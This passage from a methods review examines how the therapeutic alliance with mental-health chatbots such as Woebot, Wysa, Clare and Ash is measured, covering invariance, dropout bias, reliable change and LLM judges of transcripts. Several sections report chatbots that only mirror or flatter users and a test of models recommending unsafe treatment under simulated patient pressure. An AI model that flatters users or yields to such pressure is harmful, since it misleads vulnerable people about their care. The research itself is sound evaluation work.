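The twelve statements that Woebot users rated had a good Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, but alpha cannot show whether users see goal, task and bond as separate things. A factor analysis could, but Darcy and colleagues do not report one. The gap between Woebot's bond and task averages does not show that the two are separate, because users rate some statements higher than others even when all of them reflect one general liking. Clare's nearly equal averages also do not prove that its users gave a single overall verdict.

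Comparing a chatbot with human therapists requires measurement invariance, which a good factor analysis in each group is not enough to establish. The same statements must group together in the factor analysis for both groups, and each statement must be equally sensitive to the underlying bond in both groups. People with equally strong bonds must also give the same answer on average, whether they are rating a person or a program. If this last requirement is not met, the groups' average scores cannot be compared.

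Clients and chatbot users can give the same average score even when their bonds differ in strength. Suppose the bond could be measured directly, from 0 to 10. Clients rating a therapist answer 1, plus 0.5 for each point of bond. Chatbot users start from 3, because the chatbot is never late, bored or rude, and add only 0.25 for each point. If the average bond is 6 among clients and 4 among chatbot users, the clients' average score is 1 + 3 = 4 and the chatbot users' is 3 + 1 = 4, although the chatbot users' bond is a third weaker. A chatbot user who feels no bond would still answer 3.

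Scores could also understate the bond with a chatbot. Some users may feel close to it but refuse on principle to say that software likes them. They would score lower than therapy clients with an equally strong bond, so equal averages would hide a stronger bond with the chatbot. Without invariance, comparing 3.84 with 4.0 cannot show whether Woebot's bonds were weaker than human ones, stronger, or about the same.

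No study appears to have tested invariance between people rating human therapists and people rating chatbots. The closest is *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, which used data from a randomised trial of internet-based psychological programs. Participants worked alone, with clinician support by text, or with clinician support by video message. All of them rated their alliance with the program on a reworded short form of the Agnew Relationship Measure, and the ratings were invariant across the three groups. This is good evidence that human support in the background does not change how people interpret such a questionnaire. But everyone was rating a program, and the paper leaves open whether such ratings are comparable with ratings of clinicians in face-to-face therapy.

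The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the WAI-SR to several hundred therapy clients and several hundred chatbot users in the same week of treatment, then fit two models to the answers. One would let each statement relate to the alliance differently in the two groups, and the other would require the relationship to be the same. If the second model fits clearly worse, the groups' average scores cannot be compared directly. If only one or two statements are responsible ("likes me" is a likely candidate), researchers can let those differ and base the comparison on the rest.

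### Satisfaction, hope and the top of the scale

A valid alliance score should also differ from a measure of whether people like the product. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) offers some evidence from Reddit posts about using AI for mental health. The researchers coded posts for agreement on tasks and goals, strength of bond, and the writer's sentiment towards this use of AI. Measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association with sentiment was 0.93 for tasks and 0.79 for goals, but only 0.12 for the bond.

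A value of 0.93 is worryingly high, because agreeing with the AI on tasks and having a good opinion of it were almost the same thing in these posts. This may be partly because coders who read an enthusiastic post are inclined to mark everything in it as going well. The bond was clearly different from approval. Its strength barely predicted whether the writer of a Reddit post was glad to be using AI, and posts that combined a strong bond with negative sentiment often described addiction or emotional dependence. This complicates the Woebot result, which rests mainly on the bond.

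Early scores may also measure hope. Of the 527 people who joined the Clare study, only eight had used another digital mental health tool, so few could compare Clare with a similar tool. In a follow-up, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) looked at people who kept using Clare and answering the questionnaires. The 53 who remained after four weeks had first rated it 3.20 on average, compared with 3.76 for all 348. The 21 who remained after eight weeks had started at 2.91. If a high first score reflected a bond that brings people back, the people who stayed should have given higher first scores than the full group.

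Differences in distress could explain part of this. Clare's more anxious and depressed users gave higher alliance scores (correlation 0.37), as did its lonelier users (0.25), and more distressed users were also more likely to leave. But a score that rises with a user's need for support may measure how much the user wants a helper rather than how well the two work together. Woebot's bond scores showed no such pattern with depression, so the pattern may be specific to Clare or to the people its advertisements attracted.

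How much people use a chatbot also doesn't show whether a high alliance score reflects a bond. Among the 53 people who stayed with Clare, those who sent more messages gave somewhat lower alliance scores. But the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that people with higher D-WAI scores used chatbots more often (a correlation of 0.26). Schäfer and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure use and alliance separately. They also acknowledge that their ratings may reflect expectations, satisfaction or a tendency to treat software as a person. A team can check for some of this by asking users about their expectations before the first conversation and their satisfaction when they rate the alliance, then testing whether the alliance score predicts anything that those two answers don't.

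Ceiling effects are a simpler problem. For the statement about mutual respect, Woebot's average was 4.20 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers were, was 1.23. On a scale that stops at 5, these figures are possible only if more than half of the users chose the top answer. Those users could not have given a higher score if Woebot had treated them better. Two helpers who both get "always" from most people will also look alike on this statement, even if one is far more respectful. Woebot's total of 3.36 is well below the maximum, so the problem mainly affects the bond score. It would help to add statements that fewer users would answer with "always", such as one about whether the chatbot noticed when the user was annoyed with it.

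### The case for a perceived alliance

Someone who thinks chatbot alliances are real could accept most of these criticisms as reasons for better questionnaires. Their best argument is that the alliance in human therapy is also a matter of perception. The client fills in a form, and nobody checks whether the therapist likes the client or is hiding boredom, yet the client's rating helps predict how therapy turns out. If feeling respected makes a person more willing to try a difficult exercise, it may not matter what produced the feeling.

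Grodniewicz and Hohol call this approach mimicry, in which what matters is whether the client thinks there is a relationship. Since the digital therapeutic alliance is by definition one that the user perceives, the user is the authority on whether it exists. Woebot's users were not necessarily fooled, because Woebot presented itself openly as a robot, with robot friends and habits, and reminded people of its limits. Darcy and colleagues suspect that this openness helped the bond to form. If so, people can feel that a chatbot is on their side even when they know what it is.

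A client's perception of the alliance may predict outcomes in human therapy because it usually reflects something the therapist does, such as noticing that an exercise has gone wrong and changing it. A scripted program could produce the same perception without doing any of this, and the perception might then not predict the same outcomes. Some evidence also suggests that the client's view is only part of the alliance. *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* reports that clients give higher ratings than therapists do, but that several studies have found ratings by therapists and outside observers to be more closely related to outcomes. A chatbot conversation has no therapist to rate it, but an outside observer could still do so by reading it.

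Grodniewicz and Hohol also worry that feeling as if somebody cares may not be enough when a user has made an effort and is not getting better. Their other worry is that mimicry is a form of deception, and that it works better the more fully people are deceived. Woebot's openness weakens the objection about deception but not the first one, and we can't learn much from a survey in the first five days about whether a bond lasts when things go badly.

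The argument from perception works best for the bond, because whether a user feels respected is a fact about the user, whatever is happening inside the software. Agreement is harder to reduce to one person's feelings, because it seems to need a second party with its own view.

### The nexus argument

Brünahl and two co-authors, Daniela Cadena and Juliane Walther, object on this point. They argue that agreement on goals with present-day chatbots is mirroring, what looks like agreement on tasks is compliance, and what looks like a bond is only perceived alignment. They propose calling the relationship a "digital therapeutic nexus", since a nexus can connect things of different kinds, and they sort it into three levels.

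For a person who has slept badly since a divorce and fears that friends are tired of hearing about it, a system at the informational level lists ways to sleep better. At the supportive level, it sympathises, asks follow-up questions and offers general advice, but avoids confrontation. At the transformational level, it asks about the divorce, earlier relationships and who is around to help now, and works out a plan that fits. It also questions the person's assumptions when useful, watches for signs of strain and renegotiates the plan after a disagreement. Brünahl and colleagues expect the supportive level to be the most dangerous, because users become attached to a system that never challenges them.

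Researchers are to assign a level based on the dominant pattern over several conversations. Only the transformational level would qualify for an alliance questionnaire. The evidence that no current system has reached that level comes from papers published between 2023 and 2025. In one comparison, for example, raters found a chatbot's replies more empathic than psychotherapists' replies, but the therapists explored unhelpful patterns more and asked more clarifying questions.

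Some of this was too sweeping even for older systems. Woebot's main technique was asking users to look for distortions in thoughts such as "Nobody loves me", which Brünahl and colleagues count as a form of challenge when a human therapist does it. But Woebot could not handle a user who argued back.

Newer models can do some of that. Schmidgall and colleagues also tested their interviewer on 256 simulated patients designed to cause mistakes. Some hid a crisis behind a minor complaint, and others pressed for an unsuitable drug or refused care. The trained model recommended an unsafe treatment in 0.8% of these cases, compared with 6.2% for the untrained model, a lightweight version of Google's Gemini. Not every case depended on a prescription, so these figures are not rates of giving in to pressure, but they are inconsistent with the idea that language models always try to please. The trained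 model also asked far more questions. Its interviews with the psychiatrists had a median length of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained model.

This is still some way from the transformational level. The difficult patients were simulated, an automated grader scored the conversations, and in 12.9% of cases the trained model failed to send someone in urgent danger to emergency or urgent care. Each test was also a single encounter, so the model had no shared history to draw on and no earlier disagreement to repair. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of the role-played interviews without knowing which model was which scored the trained model higher on all 18 clinical skills, though the difference could easily have been chance for one of them, fostering a relationship. Nobody has shown that a system works at the transformational level over weeks, but the older evidence that chatbots only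 flatter is no longer a good reason to think that none could.

The checklist for the third level also has a flaw. It looks for users who show discomfort when challenged, get over it, and negotiate tasks or goals with the system. A pupil and a teacher who both want the wedding song from the first lesson, and never quarrel, would not qualify, though surely they agree. Their agreement requires that the teacher could have objected, and would have if the song had been far too hard.

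Researchers can test for that ability without waiting for a disagreement to arise. They could recruit people whose goals a good helper would question, such as getting by on four hours of sleep a night until an exam, and randomly assign them to a chatbot that raises the problem or to one that accepts any goal. Independent judges would then read the conversations and decide whether each user and chatbot had settled on a goal that both could defend. If users of the accepting chatbot report just as much agreement on goals as users of the other one, but the judges find much less, then the goal score measures what Brünahl and colleagues say it does.

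## Measuring change over repeated sessions

Repeated alliance scores can show whether users work better with a chatbot over the weeks, or like it less once the novelty wears off. But an average can also rise because dissatisfied users stop answering, and one person's score can move by half a point from measurement error alone.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, measured users' alliance with Wysa twice in December 2021. They invited 67,215 new users to rate the WAI-SR statements within five days of installing the app. Their sample was the 1,205 people who agreed, finished the form and showed signs of anxiety or depression on a short screening questionnaire. Three days later, 226 of them answered again. The average total was 3.64 the first time and 3.75 the second,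 with the largest rise in the task score (3.33 to 3.50). The abstract says the scores improved over time, but the differences were not statistically significant. Two of the four authors worked for Wysa's maker.

Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the first average, 3.64, covers all 1,205 users, while the second, 3.75, covers only the 226 who came back. Beatty and colleagues do not report the first scores of those 226 separately. If those users had also averaged 3.75 the first time, the other 979 would have averaged 3.61, and this 0.14 gap between people who returned and people who didn't could explain the entire rise.

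Suppose 1,000 people rate a chatbot in their first week. The 300 who will keep using it average 4.1, and the 700 who will leave average 3.4, so the overall average is (300 × 4.1 + 700 × 3.4) ÷ 1,000 = 3.61. A month later, only the 300 answer, and each gives the same score as before. The average is now 4.1, almost half a point higher, only because the group with the lower average has left.

Dropout can also lower an average. The people who kept using the voice chatbot Clare had given it lower first scores than the full group, so comparing everyone's first scores with the remaining users' later scores would have made the alliance appear to weaken.

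The simplest remedy is to calculate change only from people who answered both times. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, did this with 1,284 users of Ash, a generative chatbot built for mental health support. Users rated a single WAI statement, about working with Ash towards agreed goals, after their first session and again in week 4. The average rose from 3.38 to 3.64, a small increase of 0.2 standard deviations. The same people gave both ratings, so dropout can't have raised the average by changing who answered.

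The Ash result describes only users who stayed long enough to be surveyed again. They were more active than typical Ash users, and people who gave up in week 2 had no chance to report that they had lost faith in the app. In the invented example, if the average score had risen by 0.2 among the 300 stayers and fallen by 0.2 among the 700 leavers, the full group's average would have fallen by 0.08, but a paired analysis would show only the stayers' rise. The Ash study also had no comparison group, and all four authors disclosed pay or funding from Ash's maker.

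A team should therefore publish the first scores of people who stayed alongside those of people who left, and try to get a final rating from people who leave, even if it is only one question by email. Statistical models can use incomplete records, but most assume that a missing score is no lower than the person's earlier answers would suggest. That assumption fails if people leave because something has just gone wrong, so the team can recalculate the result assuming that the scores of those who left fell by, say, 0.3 points, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

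### How far one person's score must move

Suppose a user scores 3.5 in week 1 and 4.0 in week 4. To judge whether this is more than error, researchers first estimate how much a single score would vary if the alliance stayed the same. This is the standard error of measurement:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation of scores across users (SD) was 0.81 at Wysa's first measurement, and alpha was 0.89 among Woebot's users. Together these give a standard error of 0.81 × √0.11, or about 0.27 points. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so its standard error is √2 times larger, or 0.38. If nothing had changed, about 95% of differences would be within 0.74 points of zero (1.96 × 0.38). Psychologists call a change larger than this a reliable change.

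The rise from 3.5 to 4.0 is below the 0.74 threshold. On a twelve-statement form, a user would have to raise nine answers by one point each to exceed it. Anyone who starts above 4.26 can't show a reliable rise, because the scale stops at 5. If Wysa users' first scores followed a bell curve, this would apply to about 22% of them. The threshold applies only to individuals. Errors largely cancel out in the average of several hundred people, so a group can show a real change of 0.2 points even when few of its members exceed the threshold.

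Alpha only approximates the reliability this formula needs. It is calculated from a single sitting, but the error in a change score also includes whatever differs between sittings, such as a bad night's sleep or a slow connection. Retest reliability, the agreement between two ratings when the alliance has not changed, would account for these differences. If it were 0.75, the standard error would be 0.41 and the threshold would rise to 1.12 points. Alpha also increases when statements nearly repeat each other, which makes a form look more precise than it is.

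A team can estimate retest reliability by asking users to fill in the form twice, a day or two apart, with no conversation in between. The three-day gap in the Wysa study was short enough for this, but people could talk to Wysa during it, and Beatty and colleagues do not report how closely the two scores agreed.

Single statements are much less precise. In the Ash study, users' first answers accounted for 15% of the differences in their week-4 answers, a correlation of about 0.39. If that were the statement's retest reliability, an answer would have to move by 2.6 points on a five-point scale to count as a reliable change. This overstates the error, because some users' views of Ash must really have changed in four weeks. Even so, one statement can't show that a particular user is losing confidence, though it can track the average of a large group.

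### When to ask and how often

An alliance has no true baseline, since nobody can rate their work with a chatbot before talking to it. Even a rating after the first session can be too early, as the many "not applicable" answers in the study by Schmidgall and colleagues suggest. But a team that waits until week 2 will have no score for people who leave in week 1.

It makes sense to use two forms. A few questions after the first conversation will record the impressions of users who leave early, and the full WAI-SR can follow once a user has tried an exercise and come back, for example after the third session. The team should analyse the two forms separately.

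After that, measurements should be closest together while most people are still active. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety who used Ash. They assessed participants at the start, in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 10, and after 6 and 12 months, and reported alliance scores from weeks 2 and 6. In the first two weeks, 99% of participants held at least one session. This fell to 54% in weeks 7 to 10 and 35% in the second half of the year, when the median participant sent no messages. An alliance score at month 12 would therefore have come partly from people recalling a chatbot they had stopped using.

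Users who must rate the WAI-SR's twelve statements after every conversation are likely to start answering without reading them. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) describes a shorter option, the Session Rating Scale. It has four questions, answered from 0 to 10: whether the user felt heard and respected, whether the session covered what they wanted to work on, whether the approach was a good fit, and how good the session was overall. A two-month study could reasonably use this scale after one randomly chosen session a week, and the WAI-SR in weeks 1, 2, 4 and 8.

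Follow-up questions can also distort answers. PAIR is an experimental companion that helps people handle everyday emotions. After each session, it asked users to rate from 1 to 7 how well it had understood them, and prompted them for a correction if the rating was 4 or lower (Quan, Ding and colleagues, *PAIR*, 2026). A low rating therefore meant extra typing, several times a day. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), the team's longer account of the same two weeks of use, reports that 96% of these ratings were 5 or higher. Users may have been satisfied, or they may have learned that a 5 was quicker. Asking for a comment after a random selection of ratings, high and low, would avoid this problem.

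### What to log, and what to do when the model changes

Researchers can't interpret a change in scores unless they know what happened between the two measurements. At a minimum they should record:

- the date and length of every session, and how many sessions came before each rating
- whether the chatbot's memory was on, what it stored, when it updated, and whether the user edited or deleted anything
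- the name and version of the model and the instructions it ran under, with the date of every change
- other help the person was receiving, such as therapy or medication
- the reason for leaving, if the person gives one

The memory settings are easy to overlook. PAIR kept a summary of up to 150 words about each user and updated it after the evening session. One participant complained of having to repeat in a later conversation what they had told PAIR that morning. The update schedule would explain this, since the summary would not yet have included the morning's details. Without a record of the schedule, a researcher might attribute the resulting low rating to the chatbot's manner.

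The model is also likely to change during a long study. The observations by Hull and colleagues ran from May 2025 to September 2026, and a company may well change its model more than once in sixteen months. Users are poor judges of whether this has happened. One PAIR participant could not tell whether the system had improved or she had learned how to talk to it.

The best solution is to keep one model version for the whole study, if the provider allows it. If an update is unavoidable, the team can give it to a random half of users two weeks before the rest, and ask everyone to rate the alliance just before the first group gets the update and again two weeks later. If scores rise by 0.3 in the updated half and by 0.2 in the waiting half, the update accounts for about 0.1 of the rise, and the rest would have happened anyway.

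When a provider updates the model for everyone on the same day, it helps if people joined the study at different times. Some will then start using the new model in their second week and others in their sixth, so researchers can partly separate the update's effect from the effect of longer use. If everyone joined together, a jump in week 4 could be due to either the update or the length of use. The team should then report the periods before and after the update separately, and should check whether the update erased stored memories, since that alone could lower users' ratings.

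### Growth, and two kinds of difference between scores

With three or more scores per person, a growth model can estimate the average trend and how much people differ from it:

Aᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁t + uᵢ + vᵢt + eᵢₜ

Here Aᵢₜ is the alliance score of person i at time t, counted in weeks from the first score. β₀ is the average starting score and β₁ the average change per week. uᵢ is how far person i starts above or below the average, vᵢ is how much faster or slower than average that person's score changes, and eᵢₜ is what remains, including measurement error. If β₀ is 3.5 and β₁ is 0.05, the average score after eight weeks is 3.9. Someone with a uᵢ of 0.2 and a vᵢ of −0.10 starts at 3.7 and falls to 3.3 over the same period. To allow for an update to the AI, researchers can add a term δMᵢₜ, where Mᵢₜ is 0 before person i gets the new version and 1 afterwards, and δ is the jump in the score.

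Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, used a simpler version in which people start at different levels but share one slope. Twenty-four students held ten daily conversations of about five minutes with InteLLA, a voice agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini and could retrieve details from earlier talks. After each conversation, they used a seven-point scale to rate familiarity, comfort with personal topics, whether InteLLA remembered them, conversation quality, and enjoyment. Only comfort with personal topics clearly grew, by 0.081 points per session, or about 0.7 points from the first session to the last. Enjoyment rose by 0.057 points per session, but the study had too few students to tell whether this was a real increase or chance.

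PAIR users' ratings also changed unevenly. Of the 24 people who joined, 19 finished the 14 days, with 1,093 sessions between them. Their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Ratings of warmth and understanding rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance after Quan and colleagues corrected for testing ten trends. Neither study used an alliance questionnaire, but their results suggest that a total score could hide parts that develop at different speeds, which is another reason to report goal, task and bond separately.

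A growth model can't show whether the alliance is related to anything else, such as distress. For that, researchers need to distinguish two questions. One is whether people with a stronger alliance are less distressed than other people. The other is whether a person is less distressed in weeks when that person's own alliance is stronger than usual. A single model can answer both:

Dᵢₜ = c + b·Āᵢ + w·(Aᵢₜ − Āᵢ) + k·t + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

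Dᵢₜ is the distress of person i in week t, and Āᵢ is that person's average alliance score over the study. The between-person effect, b, is the difference in distress associated with an average alliance one point higher. The within-person effect, w, is the difference in distress associated with a week when someone's alliance is one point above their own average. c is a constant, k is the general change in distress per week, and uᵢ and eᵢₜ are again the person's stable difference and the remainder. The model includes k·t because if everyone's alliance rises while everyone's distress falls, the two will appear related within people even if neither affects the other.

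A user who scores 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 has an average of 3.5 and deviations of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Another who scores 4.5 every week has deviations of zero, so their scores don't help estimate w, however strong the alliance. The two effects can have opposite signs. Optimistic people might rate chatbots highly and feel less distressed, which would make b negative, while everyone might rely on the chatbot most in their worst weeks, which would make w positive. A study with one score per person would mix the two effects.

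Two scales that seem to measure the same thing when comparing people may differ more when tracking changes between sessions. In the InteLLA ratings, perceived memory and conversational quality had a ratio of 0.98 on an index where values near 1 suggest that two scales measure the same thing. For changes from one session to the next, the ratio fell to 0.75. People who thought InteLLA remembered them well also tended to think it conversed well, but their two ratings did not always change together.

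### Which came first

Even a within-person effect leaves the direction open. A user may feel better because an exercise suited them, or may feel better for some other reason and then rate the chatbot more kindly. When both directions are plausible and the question is which one the data support, researchers need a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It first removes each person's stable level of alliance and of distress (the random intercepts), along with the average for each week. It then uses what is left to predict the following week:

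aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = p·aᵢₜ + q·dᵢₜ + error

dᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = r·dᵢₜ + s·aᵢₜ + error

The small letters a and d are person i's deviations from their usual alliance and distress. The coefficients p and r show how much of a deviation carries over to the next week. If s is negative, a stronger alliance than usual comes before lower distress than usual. If q is negative, higher distress than usual comes before a weaker alliance than usual. Without the random intercepts, lasting differences between people can look like effects over time, because someone who is always content will have both a high alliance this week and low distress next week.

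The model needs at least three measurements at regular intervals, and usually several hundred people. A team that only wants to know whether scores rise doesn't need it. The model can't control for causes that vary from week to week, such as an exam that raises distress and leaves no time for the chatbot.

Sumida and colleagues say that 24 people were too few for this model, so they instead predicted each rating from the same person's ratings in the previous session, with a separate constant for each person. Conversational quality was strongly related to enjoyment in the same session (a coefficient of 0.43) but did not reliably predict any other rating in the next session. Students who felt that InteLLA remembered them were more comfortable with personal topics the following day (0.165), and enjoyment predicted a stronger sense of being remembered (0.343). The feeling that an agent remembers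 may therefore depend partly on how pleasant the last conversation was, as well as on its software. The team tested 20 such links and found that five passed the usual threshold for significance. Chance alone would produce about one, so the five are good candidates for a larger study.

### Sudden changes, and what ratings miss

A smooth trend can hide a session that went badly wrong, so Sumida and colleagues looked for "crashes" and "surges", changes between sessions that were more than one standard deviation below or above the average change, respectively. Depending on the rating, 9% to 17% of changes were crashes and 14% to 23% were surges. Measurement error alone would produce similar figures, since about 16% of values on a bell curve lie beyond one standard deviation on each side, so these percentages are not by themselves evidence of turning points. A team looking for ruptures should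 use the reliable change threshold, then read the conversation to see what happened.

Interviews with the students give better evidence that some of the changes were real. One participant said that InteLLA forgot their cat's name and repeated questions. After that, the participant stopped trying to build a relationship and used the sessions as speaking practice. Someone who does this might still rate the conversations as pleasant because they now expect less.

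PAIR users' expectations also changed. One wanted empathy at first and practical suggestions later, while another came to accept nearly identical replies as natural for an AI. If users lower their standards, the ratings they give can rise even though the chatbot is no better. The interviews also revealed problems that the high ratings for understanding did not. Twelve of the 19 participants said PAIR had forgotten things they had told it, and nine said either that their corrections did not last or that they had stopped making them. First messages became about 3% shorter each day. Some participants attributed this to efficiency, but one shared less because the advice had become repetitive.

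*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that used no alliance questionnaire. Instead, 26 students kept a diary of screenshots and completed weekly surveys and interviews while using Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for two, in random order. Both chatbots were mainly scripted at the time. At the end, the researchers classified each student's relationship with each chatbot as a bond, a light bond or no bond. Eighteen students had at least a light bond with at least one chatbot. In the list of individual results, ten of those 18 had bonded with only one, which suggests that a bond depends on how well a chatbot suits the person as well as on how readily that person bonds with software.

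Some of the students liked Woebot to choose the topic, others felt disregarded when they couldn't change it, and one wanted to lead on bad days and follow on ordinary ones. Such a user's alliance scores could change with mood even if the chatbot always behaved the same way. Researchers could check for this by asking about mood alongside each alliance rating. The interviews may also have influenced the answers, since someone who is asked every week about their relationship with a chatbot may start to think they have one. A study could test this by interviewing a random half of its participants every week and the rest only in the final week.

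One student in the diary study noticed a light bond with Woebot only after switching to Wysa and missing Woebot. A PAIR participant missed the companion on day 15, when the study was over. Researchers who stop measuring on the last day of use will not see these reactions, so the schedule should include one more short questionnaire a week or two after access ends.

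## Estimating alliance from transcripts and with AI judges

A user who stops using a chatbot in week 2 rarely fills in another questionnaire, but the transcripts remain. If a team could estimate the alliance from them, it would have a score for every session, including the last one before the user left. Trained observers and language models can both rate transcripts. Some researchers replace users with a language model that plays a client, talks to the chatbot and then fills in the WAI.

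These scores measure different things. The client's rating records what the session was like for the client. An observer's rating records how well two people seemed to be working together, based on what they said. A language model's rating estimates either the client's rating or an observer's, depending on how researchers trained or instructed the model. A simulated client's rating estimates what an invented person would have answered.

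### What observers can find in a transcript

Observers often use the WAI-O-S, a version of the short WAI whose twelve statements describe the client and the counsellor from an observer's point of view. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, wrote guidelines for using it with text-based counselling in China. For each statement, the guidelines describe what kind of conversation should get each score from 1 to 5. Observers start at 3 and need evidence to go higher or lower, which helps to prevent a ceiling effect. Three of the guidelines' developers rated 79 sessions, and their intraclass correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) were 0.76 for goal, 0.66 for task and 0.65 for bond.

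The team then tested four language models on the same sessions. GPT-4's average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.39 when it received only the statements, and 0.50 when it also received the guidelines and had to cite evidence from the conversation. GLM-4 gave almost identical scores each time it rated a session (0.99), but its correlation with the experts' scores never exceeded 0.47.

### One pipeline, step by step

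CARE, the model that Li and colleagues presented in February 2026, predicts the client's own rating instead of an expert's. Its data are 793 sessions of 50 minutes from the same collection, with 82 clients who filled in the WAI-SR after each one. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the whole transcript and one of the twelve statements, such as "I am clearer about how I might change".
2. It predicts the client's answer from 1 to 5 and gives supporting evidence. If the client wrote that they still didn't know what to do, it might predict a 2.
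3. After doing this for all twelve statements, the program averages the predictions for each part, just as researchers average a client's own answers.
4. The researchers compare this with the client's own score. If the program predicts 2.5 for task and the client's average was 3.25, the prediction is 0.75 too low.

To build CARE, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the clients' ratings and 9,516 short explanations of them. GPT-4o drafted each explanation after seeing the client's actual rating, and a counselling expert corrected the draft, so the explanations are plausible reasons for a known rating rather than reasons the clients gave. The researchers always tested CARE on clients it had not trained on, so it could not rely on having learned how a particular client tends to answer.

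These are the correlations with clients' ratings:

| Source of the score | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ratings alone | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

CARE clearly beats the general models on goal, but barely on task. Both general models are old, and newer ones may match CARE.

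The comparison with counsellors is less fair than it looks, because they filled in their own version of the WAI-SR instead of guessing the client's answers. Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026) collected such guesses in *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*. After 106 video conversations with interviewers, 38 depressed hospital patients rated whether they felt better, found the conversation helpful and found it easy to share personal information, and the interviewers guessed these ratings. The interviewers' guesses correlated at 0.37 with the patients' answers, compared with 0.29 for the best text model. Averaging a text model's prediction with the interviewer's guess raised the correlation to 0.40, so each contributed something the other lacked, but a chatbot session has no interviewer who could provide a guess.

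CARE's errors are also larger than its correlations suggest. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference from clients' scores) was 1.00 for goal, 1.05 for task and 0.70 for bond. Judging by the spread of the clients' ratings, a program that gave every session the overall average would have had errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86. CARE can help a service decide which sessions to review first, but its estimates are a poor substitute for an individual client's own score.

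One client arrived late and left early, but CARE mistakenly predicted a high level of respect because the client's words were polite. Another praised the earlier counselling and then withdrew into minimal replies, and CARE gave too much weight to the praise. Still, its scores reflect more than niceness. In 300 other sessions, they were higher when a counsellor challenged a client who responded well, and lower when a counsellor offered support to a client who responded badly.

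### Agreement with observers, and inflated empathy

A model's ratings can agree well with observers' ratings and still fail to reflect what clients experience. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate rapport in transcripts of therapy with 37 clients, based on the four bond statements of the WAI-O-S. On 200 excerpts, its ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 and an ordinary correlation of 0.68 with those of trained students.

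Chen and colleagues expected clients to reveal more about themselves after a session with good rapport. Across 1,573 sessions, the association was −0.003, effectively zero. By contrast, a therapist's empathy and exploratory questions were each associated with slightly more disclosure in the client's next turn (0.086). Chen and colleagues suggest that their rapport score reflects what an observer sees, which is not closely related to what the client feels, but they had no client ratings to test this. Alternatively, rapport in one session may have little effect on disclosure in the next.

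Language models also tend to overrate warmth. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, October 2025) compared four language-model judges with three clinical experts. Both groups rated replies to 1,000 messages about mental health on seven qualities. Each message had ten replies, nine from language models and one from a human. The judges' empathy scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale.

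The judges still put the systems in much the same order for empathy, with a consistency of 0.84 to 0.91, but agreement on the actual scores was only 0.29 to 0.50. For safety, even consistency ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, perhaps partly because the experts rated nearly every system close to 5. The researchers left out judges' ratings of their own replies.

These agreement figures use each system's average over 1,000 conversations, which hides most of the error in single ratings. On individual replies, the judges' empathy ratings typically differed from the experts' by about 1.1 points. A judge that can rank nine chatbots may therefore be unable to tell a user's good session from a bad one. The benchmark also covered only single replies, which are too short for an alliance to develop.

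### Scoring generated sessions

Researchers also use WAI ratings to evaluate counselling sessions that language models generate, often as training data for other models. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) divides the counsellor's role among several language-model agents. Five draft replies using different techniques, such as reflection or questioning, while others plan the session, choose the techniques and combine the drafts. Another model plays a client with a positive, neutral or negative attitude. GPT-4o then scores the 40-turn session on twelve WAI statements, each from 1 to 7.

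MAGneT's sessions averaged 4.94 for task, 4.78 for goal and 5.01 for bond, compared with 4.86, 4.73 and 4.93 for the best earlier method. Only the bond difference was statistically significant. Yet clinical psychologists who compared sessions without knowing their source preferred MAGneT's 77% of the time, averaged over nine qualities. They did not rate the alliance itself, but if the sessions differed as much as they thought, the WAI scores showed little of that difference.

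For clients with a negative attitude, GPT-4o rated the client's emotions slightly more favourably with the earlier method, while the psychologists preferred MAGneT on every quality. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to bias in the judge, because good counselling can bring out negative feelings that lower the judge's ratings. Alternatively, GPT-4o and the psychologists may have been rating different things, since a client can leave a useful session in a worse mood.

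*Interactive Agents* (2024) used a language-model judge to compare simulated counselling sessions with real ones, and the simulated sessions scored higher on all three parts of the alliance. For goal, the simulated sessions averaged 6.05 out of 7 and the real ones 5.51, and the simulated scores varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.27 against 0.74). The simulated counsellor may have been better at agreeing on goals, but two language models in conversation also tend to agree neatly and explicitly, which a third can easily recognise.

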